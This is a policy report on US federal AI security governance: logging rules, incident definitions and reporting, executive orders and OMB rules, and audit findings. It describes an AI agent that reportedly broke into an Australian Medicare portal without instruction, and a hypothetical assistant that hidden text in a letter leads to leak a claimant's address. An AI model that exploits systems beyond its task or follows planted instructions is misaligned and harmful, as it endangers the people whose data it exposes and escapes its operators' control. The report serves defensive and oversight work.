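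**Faster detection and containment** comes next because it depends on somebody acting in time. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed, which gives defenders something to notice. CISA advises defenders to look for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. But in GAO's example of the malware-testing lab, the attacker used AI to become harder to detect, so an agency should not count on every automated attack being easy to detect.

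Authority to act can matter as much as detection. For example, if a three-hour attack on the benefits agency starts at 1 a.m., an analyst might see the alert at 1:30. If she needs a director's permission to disconnect the upload server and reaches him at 7 a.m., the attack will have ended three hours earlier. If the agency has approved that step in advance, she can take it immediately. CISA recommends naming people who may carry out approved and tested containment actions, and the FBI's new Countershift programme makes a similar point, according to Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens in Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*.

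The approval should cover actions that do little harm if the alarm is false. Taking the upload website offline for an hour is an inconvenience, but doing the same to the payment system on the wrong day could leave claimants without money. AISI's test can't show how much a quick response would help, because the test network had no defenders.

**AI-assisted defence** ranks last for now, although it may become more important. GAO reports that defenders use AI to analyse network traffic, find flaws in source code and search large amounts of data quickly. It also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI performs these tasks, and that the tools are a new target for attackers. The benefits agency would have to test a defensive agent the same way as its letter-answering assistant, because an attacker could plant instructions in the logs it reads.

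Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes matter more to them. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can move on to another, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down the payment system harms the people the agency serves. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* also predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, but could strengthen security in the long run with investment and coordination.

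One policy option from GAO is to require a person to authorise consequential actions that a defensive AI starts. This would prevent some serious mistakes but bring back the delay that automation is supposed to remove. The benefits agency could let the AI disconnect the upload server by itself but require a person to approve disconnecting the payment system. GAO also suggests keeping a predictable, rule-based alternative for critical security functions in case the AI fails. For example, a simple rule could cut off the upload server whenever it tries to contact the case-file database.

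## Recording, reporting and recovering from AI incidents

Disconnecting a server or an assistant can stop an attack, but staff still have to find out what happened and whom it harmed. Suppose the benefits agency started using its assistant before it adopted the one-case rule. The man's letter got the assistant to include his former wife's new address in a reply, which a caseworker posted. Three weeks later, she phoned to say that he had written to her there. The database log shows that the assistant's account opened her file that month, along with thousands of others, but it doesn't record why.

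### What an agency needs to record

To explain the leak, investigators need a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs and of the assistant's permissions.

| Record | In the man's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The standing instructions and the converted letter, white lines included | Whether the letter contained an attack |
| Retrieved documents | Both claimants' files, as they were that day | Which personal details the model received |
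| Tool calls | The request for the former wife's file, the result and the time | When the attack succeeded, and whether other letters caused similar requests |
| Model version and settings | The exact version that processed the letter | Whether a recent update made the assistant easier to fool |
| Permissions | A credential that could open every file | Why the database allowed the request |
| Output and approval | The draft, the caseworker's changes and what her screen showed | Whether she could have noticed the address |

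Without the prompt, investigators can't tell an attack from a mistake, such as the model confusing two people with the same name. They need to know which it was because an attacker may have sent more letters, while a mix-up over names would mean checking other claimants who share a name.

Running the letter through the assistant again may not reproduce the original output, because the assistant can respond differently to the same input and the supplier may have replaced the model since. The agency therefore has to store the outputs as well as the inputs.

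### Storage and privacy

Text records take up little storage. If the record of one letter takes up 100 kilobytes, an office that handles 2,000 letters a week needs about 10 gigabytes a year. Records of an agent that works through a computer screen take up much more. If the agent saves 200 screenshots per letter at 500 kilobytes each, a year's records come to about 10 terabytes, a thousand times as much.

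Privacy is the stronger objection to keeping a complete log. The log duplicates claimants' medical reports and bank details, and an intruder who stole it would get a year of letters without breaking into the case-file database.

The agency can reduce this risk by splitting the record. Security analysts get an event log with times, case numbers, tool calls, versions and approvals, but none of the letters' text. The converted letter and the draft go into the case file, under the same access rules as the original letter. The event log holds hashes of the converted letter and the draft so that investigators can detect later changes. The database also has to keep old versions of each file so that investigators can tell which address the model received.

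This arrangement slows investigations because analysts need permission to open each case file. It also prevents them from searching all the letters for a newly discovered attack, unless the agency lets a program run the search and report only the matches. The event log still needs protection, since a case number can reveal that someone receives disability benefits.

### OMB's logging memorandum

The main federal rule on logs is OMB memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, issued on 22 May 2026. It replaced a 2021 memorandum that required 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage, according to GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*. OMB concluded that keeping so much data was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies".

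The new memorandum covers civilian agencies' systems, including those that suppliers run for them. Agencies must keep logs so they can notice and respond to unusual activity as it happens and investigate suspected break-ins afterwards. At a minimum, the logs must help an agency determine who performed an operation, which data they opened, changed or destroyed, how much data an incident affected, and how the attacker got in. If CISA or the FBI asks for logs after a suspected compromise, the agency must provide them as far as the law allows.

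M-26-14 discusses AI as something attackers use and as a way to analyse logs, but it does not mention prompts or tool calls. The better reading is that the benefits agency must keep the letter as the model received it, along with its database and network logs, because the letter is how the attack got in. But OMB has not spelled this out, so agencies may read the requirement differently. The benefits agency could argue that its logs are enough because they show which files the assistant opened.

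The memorandum measures each system's progress on a scale from 0 to 4. The deadlines run from the publication of CISA's "logging reference architecture", a detailed guide to carrying out the memorandum. Staff can analyze searchable logs immediately but may have to fetch retrievable ones from an archive first.

| Level | Searchable for | Retrievable for | Share of required events covered by alerts | Deadline after CISA's guide |
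|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | 6 months | Under 50% | 120 days |
| 2 | No minimum | 12 months | 50–70% | 180 days |
| 3 | 3 months | 12 months | At least 70% | 320 days |
| 4 | 6 months | 12 months | At least 95% | None |

A system's overall level is its lowest score on any of five elements, which also include how complete the agency's equipment inventory is and how well the logs are protected. CISA had until 20 August 2026 to publish its guide. If it did so that day, agencies have until 18 December to reach level 1 and until 6 July 2027 to reach level 3.

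The memorandum is inconsistent about how long agencies must keep logs searchable. Its list of minimum requirements sets six months, but its scale requires this only at level 4, which no agency has a deadline to reach. The benefits agency should plan to keep its logs searchable for six months, because it may not learn of an incident until long after it happens.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

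OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones, to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It found a way, without an account or password, to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page.

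The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia that its own assessment had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or gained lasting access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said on 24 September that there was no evidence so far of access to personal information or of a wider compromise. The portal holds statistics rather than patients' files, which limited the possible harm.

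The agent may have reached other systems. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three more government systems may have been compromised. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledges unauthorised access to "Australian government websites", in the plural.

It took 92 days for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office:

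| Stage | Dates in Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Until OpenAI had documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first delay arose from a failure to detect the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past training and test runs, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Services Australia had not found it, although a server that runs an outsider's instructions and saves a new file should leave traces in its logs.

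According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI then waited to contact agencies because it wanted to give them a full account, and now accepts it should have shared its early findings sooner. It eventually wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours. The security team began to verify the report on Monday, after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. Coker says the national cyber security centre received a report that same day. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, two days before the public announcement.

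About 90% of the delay therefore came before the government had any notice. Faster handling in Canberra would have saved a few days, while requiring OpenAI to report within a week of discovery could have saved about three weeks. Australia now plans to make AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

Those three weeks matter because logs expire. Services Australia confirmed the flaw 88 days after the breach. By then, a US agency at level 3 of OMB's scale would have had its June logs readily searchable for only about four more days, and a supplier that deleted prompts after 30 days would already have deleted those from the time of the breach.

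### Why definitions of an incident strain

The agent broke in without being told to. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), concluded that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious activity but not for a novel incident of this kind. It also found that officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia.

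US law defines an incident as an event that, "without lawful authority", actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policies. A break-in meets this definition whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. But the definition focuses on the system harmed and includes little about an AI that causes the harm.

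NIST, NSA and CISA's voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), introduces a separate term, "SI control incident", for the second problem. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. The AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed because an attacker gave the instruction.

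Applied to the cases here, the two definitions give these results:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| The man's hidden text makes the assistant leak an address | Yes | No, because he instructed it |
| The assistant can't open a file and finds a way around the block | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant misstates a rule and a claimant misses an appeal deadline | Probably not | Probably not |
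| OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Yes, at Services Australia | Yes, at OpenAI |

The agencies that drew this boundary do not describe it consistently. In its press release about the guidance, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". The leaked address would fit that description because the caseworker did not intend the leak, but the guidance excludes it.

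The missed appeal deadline shows a different gap, because a claimant can lose money without any breach of security. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, proposes one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from an AI's misuse or malfunction, including false statements. The second would cover the missed deadline. NIST plans separate work on each category, but the work on misuse and malfunction will concentrate on national security and public safety, so it may offer a benefits office little help with a wrong letter.

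### What NIST plans to change

NIST's general guide to handling incidents is Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, finished in April 2025, makes incident response part of an organisation's everyday risk management (NIST, 2025). The guide is for response teams in any organisation, whether or not they use AI.

That wide audience makes it hard to decide what to add. Nelson (2026) points out in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that AI may be the target of an attack, a means of deceiving people or a way for attackers to do more. In some incidents only the attacker has AI. An update limited to attacks on AI systems would help the benefits agency with the man's letter, but would not have helped Services Australia, whose portal was an ordinary website.

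More than 400 people attended the May workshop, and NIST published the findings on 2 November as IR 8621. Its announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the work still to do. NIST intends to update SP 800-61, though the announcement gives no date, and may write new material to help model developers prepare for incidents. The list also includes monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and dividing responsibility among developers, the organisations that deploy AI and users.

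The Medicare breach, a month after the workshop, involved most of these gaps. For the benefits agency, the most pressing is the division of responsibility, because the supplier holds some of the evidence and controls the model. Until NIST provides guidance, the agency has to specify in its contract what evidence each party preserves and who contacts whom.

### Responding to the leak at the benefits office

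Staff **suspend the assistant's credentials** by blocking its entry in the registry and cancelling any credentials still in use. They should keep the account, because its settings are evidence. They also hold any unposted replies the assistant has drafted. Caseworkers then answer letters without the assistant, so the agency needs a plan for the backlog before an incident happens. Meanwhile, a manager helps the woman get protection without waiting for the investigation.

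The agency preserves the evidence before it repairs anything, since a repair can overwrite the settings that allowed the leak. Staff copy the logs, the original upload, the converted letter, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the permission settings, and compute a hash of each. They also tell the supplier to stop its 30-day deletion of prompts.

Staff can use the event log to find the affected cases. If the assistant has processed 20,000 letters and opened a file other than the letter-writer's in 300 cases, staff can compare those 300 replies with the files instead of rereading all 20,000. Most will concern couples or families, but a few may have disclosed someone else's information.

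This search would miss letters that falsified a summary of the writer's own case, because the assistant opened only the correct file. To find those, the agency can search the stored letters for text invisible in the original, and have caseworkers reread any that affected a payment. The agency should also remove the man's letter from the assistant's search index so it can't cause another leak.

Returning to the last tested version would not fix this leak, because nobody had altered anything and the previous version would leak the address just as easily. It would help if an attacker had altered a tool's description or a supplier's update had caused the problem. Here the agency has to add the one-case rule first. The red team then repeats the attack with the man's letter and with new variations. If the assistant passes, it can go back to sorting letters first and regain access to case files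 later.

**Notify.** Several deadlines apply to a US agency, and they start at different moments.

| Who must hear | Deadline | Whether the leak triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | One hour after the agency's top-level security team identifies a possible compromise | Yes |
| Congress | Seven days after the agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident occurred | Probably not for one address |
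| People whose data leaked | As quickly as practicable and without unreasonable delay | Yes |

The first deadline comes from CISA's notification guidelines for federal agencies, and the other two come from federal information security law. OMB's guidance has treated a breach as major if it affects the personal information of at least 100,000 people, or if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security or public confidence. An agency may therefore not have to tell Congress about a leak that endangers one person's life.

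These deadlines apply to the agency, not to the developer of an outside AI agent that breaks into its systems. They also depend on someone noticing the incident. CISA's one-hour deadline would not start while a warning sat unread in a public inbox, so the benefits agency should send outside security reports straight to staff who are on duty day and night.

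## Who sets the priorities in the United States and how they are enforced

Some American security priorities are law, some are orders within the executive branch, and many are only advice. The benefits agency would break a federal rule if it took a day to tell CISA about the leaked address, but it was allowed to let an AI agent handle medical records, even though the joint guidance of May 2026 advises against this. Even a binding rule may have little effect if nobody checks whether agencies follow it.

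### From a law to a working control

FISMA makes the head of each agency responsible for its security. For civilian agencies, OMB sets the policy and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through CISA, issues directives to carry it out. According to *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), an evaluation for the Treasury's office of inspector general, OMB can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with its policies. DHS must also consider NIST's guidance so that its directives do not contradict NIST's standards.

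The table follows two priorities down this chain.

| Step | Repairing dangerous flaws quickly | Limiting what an AI assistant can open |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Binding: FISMA's duty to protect systems | Binding: the same general duty |
| President | Binding on CISA: Executive Order 14409 calls for directives | Executive Order 14409 does not mention it |
| Government-wide rule | Binding: BOD 26-04 sets deadlines | Binding: least privilege, in general terms. Advice: the joint guidance on agents and NIST's unfinished overlays |
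| Agency policy | Binding on staff | Binding on staff, if the agency writes one |
| Authorisation | An official accepts the remaining risk | An official accepts the remaining risk |
| Report | Yearly FISMA report | Yearly FISMA report and AI inventory |
| Audit | Inspectors general score flaw repair every year | Inspectors general may examine it along with other access controls |

A federal standard, FIPS 200, requires agencies to use NIST's baselines, and the moderate baseline includes least privilege. But each agency decides what access an assistant's task needs. The benefits agency could decide that an assistant that handles all letters needs access to all files, and the authorising official could accept the risk. A repair deadline leaves less room for interpretation because an auditor only has to compare the repair date with the deadline.

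Auditors can recommend changes but cannot make them. When an auditor finds a weakness, the agency normally agrees to fix it by a certain date and later submits evidence that it has done so.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2 covers government systems and sets six tasks, five of them due within 30 days. Section 3 covers the most capable AI models.

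| Task | Lead | Due | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | "Appropriate and expeditious action" |
| Prioritise the defence of the Pentagon's systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | "Appropriate and expeditious action" |
| Strengthen civilian agencies' defences | CISA | 2 July | Directives and other guidance |
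| Coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | Treasury | 2 July | An AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which companies may join |
| Look for grants that could fund AI tools for detecting flaws | OMB | 2 July | A decision on whether money is available |
| Recruit more security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | Wider hiring routes through the US Tech Force |

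CISA issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June, three weeks early. The order also told CISA to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals obtain advanced models, but that work was less advanced. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 11 June that officials were considering whether CISA should scan agencies' networks with Mythos, an AI model designed to find unknown flaws.

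Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the other bodies finished their tasks, because the order does not require them to publish anything. Where the order only requires a committee to take "appropriate" action, almost any action by the deadline would comply.

Two of the deadlines are also in the wrong order. CISA had until 2 July to help others obtain "covered frontier models" where appropriate, but the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies did not have to set the threshold for that label until 1 August.

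The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out other gaps. The order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It is also unclear which organisations should do technical work such as designing the tests for models. Under section 3, AI companies may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order rules out using that section to create a compulsory licence. An agency therefore can't count on the government having tested the model it rents.

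Priorities that rest only on an executive order can disappear quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, contained some similar tasks. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, and FedRAMP took down its AI prioritisation framework eight days later. OMB's rules on agencies' use of AI have a firmer basis because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue them. In April 2025 the new administration replaced the Biden-era memorandum instead of simply cancelling it.

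### OMB's rules for agencies' own AI

The replacement is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. In it, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to manage the risks of its most consequential uses. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) still referred agencies to M-25-21, and a White House list of OMB memoranda showed no successor in early July 2026.

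Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who promotes the use of AI and oversees compliance with the risk rules. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The two duties can conflict, because an officer whose success depends on adoption has a reason to classify an AI use as low-risk. M-25-21 provides some checks by requiring large agencies to have an AI governance board chaired at deputy-secretary level, and by requiring someone who did not help develop a high-impact system to review its impact assessment.

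The rules depend heavily on the "high-impact" label, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Vought lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on whether someone remains eligible for benefits. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

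An AI system can still be high-impact when a person makes the final decision. If the benefits agency's caseworkers rely mainly on the assistant's summaries to approve payments, the assistant is probably high-impact even though it only drafts letters. The agency has a better argument that the assistant is not high-impact if caseworkers read the original medical reports.

A high-impact use must follow seven minimum practices. For the benefits assistant, they would mean roughly the following:

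| Practice | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Staff test the assistant on realistic letters, by querying the supplier's service if they can't inspect the model. |
| Impact assessment | Staff record its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and rights. A named person accepts the risk. |
| Monitoring | People regularly check its performance and security. |
| Training | Caseworkers learn how to interpret its output and what it gets wrong. |
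| Human oversight | Caseworkers can intervene, and the system has a fail-safe where practicable. |
| Appeals | Claimants can have a person review a decision and can appeal where appropriate. |
| Feedback | Claimants and caseworkers can report problems. |

The seven practices deal mainly with mistakes and unfair decisions, so an agency could follow all of them and still give the assistant an account that can open every file. Vought lists deliberate manipulation of a model among the risks, and good testing might reveal the excessive access, but the requirement to limit access comes from the ordinary control baselines.

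Vought also separates acceptance of an AI's risks from the authorisation to operate. The benefits agency therefore needs someone, such as a benefits manager, to accept the risks of using the assistant, and a security official to authorise the system. Each could assume that the other had considered hidden instructions in letters. The agency can avoid this by giving both officials the red team's results.

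There are two ways to avoid some or all of the minimum practices:

- **Pilots.** A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer approves it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum number of users or months, so an agency could call a large trial a pilot.
- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and has to confirm every year that the reasons still apply. The agency publishes a summary where the law allows.

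Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. If a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using the AI. In the benefits office, caseworkers would go back to writing letters themselves. This is the strictest rule in M-25-21, but it works only if the agency has correctly identified its high-impact uses.

### Defence and national security systems

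M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, which include those that handle classified information or support intelligence, military command and weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the security rules for these systems. The committee uses NIST's catalogue but keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability instead of the high-water mark. CISA's directives do not cover national security systems or certain other systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

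The Pentagon's ordinary office software, such as a chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about leave, is probably not a national security system, so M-25-21 would apply to it. However, the department does not have to list its individual AI uses in the public inventory, which makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

Congress added requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gives the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems and models. Section 1513 requires it to develop a framework of security requirements for companies that supply AI. A later president could not cancel these provisions by executive order.

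On 5 June 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to make the most advanced AI models widely available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. This help could include joint testing.

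These are goals, and an assessor would need more specific requirements to decide whether a system met them. For example, "controllable" could mean that an operator can cancel an agent's credentials within a minute, or only that the agent usually follows instructions.

### How inspectors general score agencies

Each year, an agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates its security programme under FISMA. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) sets out the questions and a five-level scale:

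1. Ad hoc: the agency has no formal policies and reacts to problems as they arise.
2. Defined: it has written policies but does not follow them consistently.
3. Consistently implemented: it follows them but lacks good measures of how well they work.
4. Managed and measurable: it measures how well they work and makes changes based on the results.
5. Optimised: its policies are fully established, and it updates them regularly as threats change.

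OMB regards level 4 as effective. The inspectors general score 20 core metrics and five supplementary ones, and average the results for each of the six functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They can then use their judgement and may call a programme effective even if it averages below 4.

The metrics' questions on governance, suppliers, inventories and risk management, where one might most expect to find AI, do not mention it. Neither do the five supplementary metrics. An inspector general can still take AI into account, for instance by lowering the score for an agency's system inventory if it omits the agency's chatbots.

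The averages can hide a serious weakness in one system. Suppose the benefits agency scores 4 on every core metric except one of the five in the "identify" function, where it gets 3 because nobody assessed the assistant's risks. Its average falls to 3.8 for that function and 3.97 across all six functions. The inspector general could reasonably call the programme effective, even though a letter could still make the assistant leak an address.

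OMB and the inspectors general's council had planned a comprehensive review of the metrics for fiscal year 2026. On 17 March 2026 they told inspectors general to reuse the 2025 version, according to Treasury OIG. The questions on repairing flaws therefore still cite BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01, which CISA replaced in June. OMB and the council will need to update those questions before inspectors general can use them to check compliance with the new deadlines.

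They have also tested a scoring formula that gives double weight to basic metrics, including system inventories. If an agency averaged 3 on the basic metrics and 4 on the other core metrics, its weighted score would be (2 × 3 + 4) / 3, or about 3.3. The weighting would make it harder for an agency to offset a poor inventory with good scores elsewhere, but the score still would not reflect whether the agency had tested its AI.

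The available ratings are mostly poor. FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* gives government-wide figures for 2021 and 2022. Ernst & Young's *The Department of Health and Human Services’ FY 2025 Federal Information Security* (2026) covers the health department for 2025, and USDA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Federal Information Security Modernization Act* covers the Department of Agriculture (USDA).

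| Who | Fiscal year | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 23 large agencies | 2021 | 18 not effective |
| 23 large agencies | 2022 | 15 not effective |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 2025 | Not effective |
| Department of Agriculture | 2026 | Level 3, not effective |
| Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council | 2026 | Level 4, effective |

The Gulf Coast council, which helps restore the coast after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, has no servers, only laptops connected to leased services. It averaged 3.82 on the core metrics and 4.22 on the supplementary ones. Its evaluators placed three of the six functions at level 3 but rated all six effective, whereas USDA's overall level 3 counted as ineffective. Such differences can be reasonable, since a few laptops are easier to protect than a large department, but they make comparing agencies by level alone misleading.

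The DoW Office of Inspector General made recommendations in July in *The DoW’s FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), but cautioned that the results did not fully represent the Pentagon's overall rating.

### What audits of agencies' AI have found

Inspectors general can also examine AI separately from the yearly scoring, as USDA's did in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The report found that 73 of the 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory had no authorisation, although USDA rules require every system to have one before it operates. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, so only seven of the 82 (about 9%) had both an authorisation and complete records. Several AI uses may run on one system, so the number of unauthorised systems could be lower than 73. USDA relied on its offices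 to report their own AI uses, and the inspectors could not confirm that the inventory was complete.

USDA OIG also checked seven requirements from M-25-21:

| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | 2 June 2025 | Yes |
| Write a compliance plan | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | 30 September 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI inventory | Every year | Yes |
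| Update internal policies | 29 December 2025 | No |
| Write a generative AI policy | 29 December 2025 | No |
| Follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI | 3 April 2026 | No |

USDA had appointed an official and published its plans, but had not changed the rules its staff work under. One of the missed requirements, writing a generative AI policy, may be less strict than the table suggests. M-25-21 uses "should" for that policy and "must" for updating internal policies, although its closing list of actions includes both.

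The inspectors then picked eight AI uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions. USDA's information office had not carried out or documented the required reviews. That undermines the duty to stop non-compliant uses, since a department that hasn't classified its AI cannot know which uses the duty covers. The inspectors concluded that USDA had put adopting AI ahead of securing and governing it.

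Other audits found broader weaknesses in AI management. In December 2025, the Energy Department's inspector general found that the department had no enterprise-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reports. In March 2026, GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks from AI and provide more guidance or information-sharing. In a separate report, GAO asked four agencies to systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases.

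These reports contain ten recommendations in all:

| Auditor | Recommendations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| USDA's inspector general | Four, on classifying AI, policies, the inventory, and authorisation before use | All open in May 2026. USDA set target dates of 30 June, 30 September and, for two of them, 31 December. |
| GAO, on privacy | Two, to OMB | Both open in April 2026 |
| GAO, on purchases | Four, to the Pentagon, DHS, GSA and the Department of Veterans Affairs | The agencies agreed to all four. |

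GAO keeps a recommendation open on its *Information Security* page until it has confirmed what the agency did in response. USDA's inspectors likewise asked for evidence, such as a copy of the new checklist for AI purchases. A checklist shows that a process exists, but the inspectors would have to examine a sample of purchases to find out whether staff use it.

### What happens to an agency that misses a deadline

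Agencies that fail to meet federal security requirements usually face few immediate consequences. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for missing a deadline, though the president can dismiss the officials responsible. CISA's directives are mandatory, but CISA cannot fine an agency. Federal law lets OMB recommend a smaller technology budget for an agency or restrict how the agency spends its money. A smaller budget can be counterproductive as a penalty for poor security, because an agency with less money may repair fewer flaws.

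The consequences for USDA were a critical public report and four recommendations, none of which told the department to turn off the 73 unauthorised AI uses. Turning them off could have interrupted useful work, and some may have carried little risk. But if unauthorised systems can keep running, managers who want a new tool quickly have less reason to wait for an assessment.

People harmed by a failure have few ways to enforce these rules. Both Executive Order 14409 and M-25-21 state that they give the public no rights. The woman whose address leaked might be able to sue the benefits agency under another law, such as the Privacy Act, but not for breaking OMB's AI rules.

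Much of the pressure therefore has to come from CISA, OMB and Congress. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Its parent department, DHS, reopened on 30 April 2026 after an interruption that began in mid-February, according to the White House list of memoranda. CISA issued BOD 26-04 six weeks later. Helping more than a hundred agencies follow a directive takes far more people than writing it, so the loss of staff may matter more once the deadlines take effect on 7 December.

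CISA also seems to have little part in the White House's newest AI project. On 4 October, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). CISA was absent from the announcement, as Geller noted the next day (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

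CISA was still missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force a month later, though it may be contributing in private. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who say that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Neither of the task force's leaders is responsible for the everyday security of civilian agencies, so any priority it sets for those agencies would have to go through OMB or CISA to become binding.

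Congress can hold hearings, attach conditions to funding and change the law. Senator Grassley's letter requesting documents and answers about the reported ChatGPT uploads is an example of its everyday oversight. Congress can also weaken security by failing to act. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks that use AI. The law that supports sharing information about cyber threats expires in December 2026. If Congress does not renew it, companies may be more reluctant to report attacks because they would lose its legal protections.

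### Whether AI-specific controls should be mandatory

Agencies must already secure their AI under general rules, but people disagree about whether they also need mandatory rules specific to AI. Supporters of such rules can point out that M-25-21's minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, while an assistant can leak an address even when its output isn't used to make a decision. Specific rules are also easier to audit. An inspector general can readily check whether a tool for answering letters opens files other than the letter-writer's, but may argue with an agency for months over whether its oversight is "suitable".

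USDA's failures partly support the other side. The department neglected a long-standing rule that applied to all its systems, and it might have neglected an additional rule for AI too. Detailed technical requirements can also become outdated. If OMB had required agencies to use spotlighting, they would now have to maintain a defence that adaptive attacks almost always beat in testing. NIST's overlays would be the natural basis for compulsory controls, but NIST has not finished them. OMB has also been moving away from checklists. For example, CISA's metrics encourage inspectors general to consider the practical effect of a weak control, not just whether the control exists.

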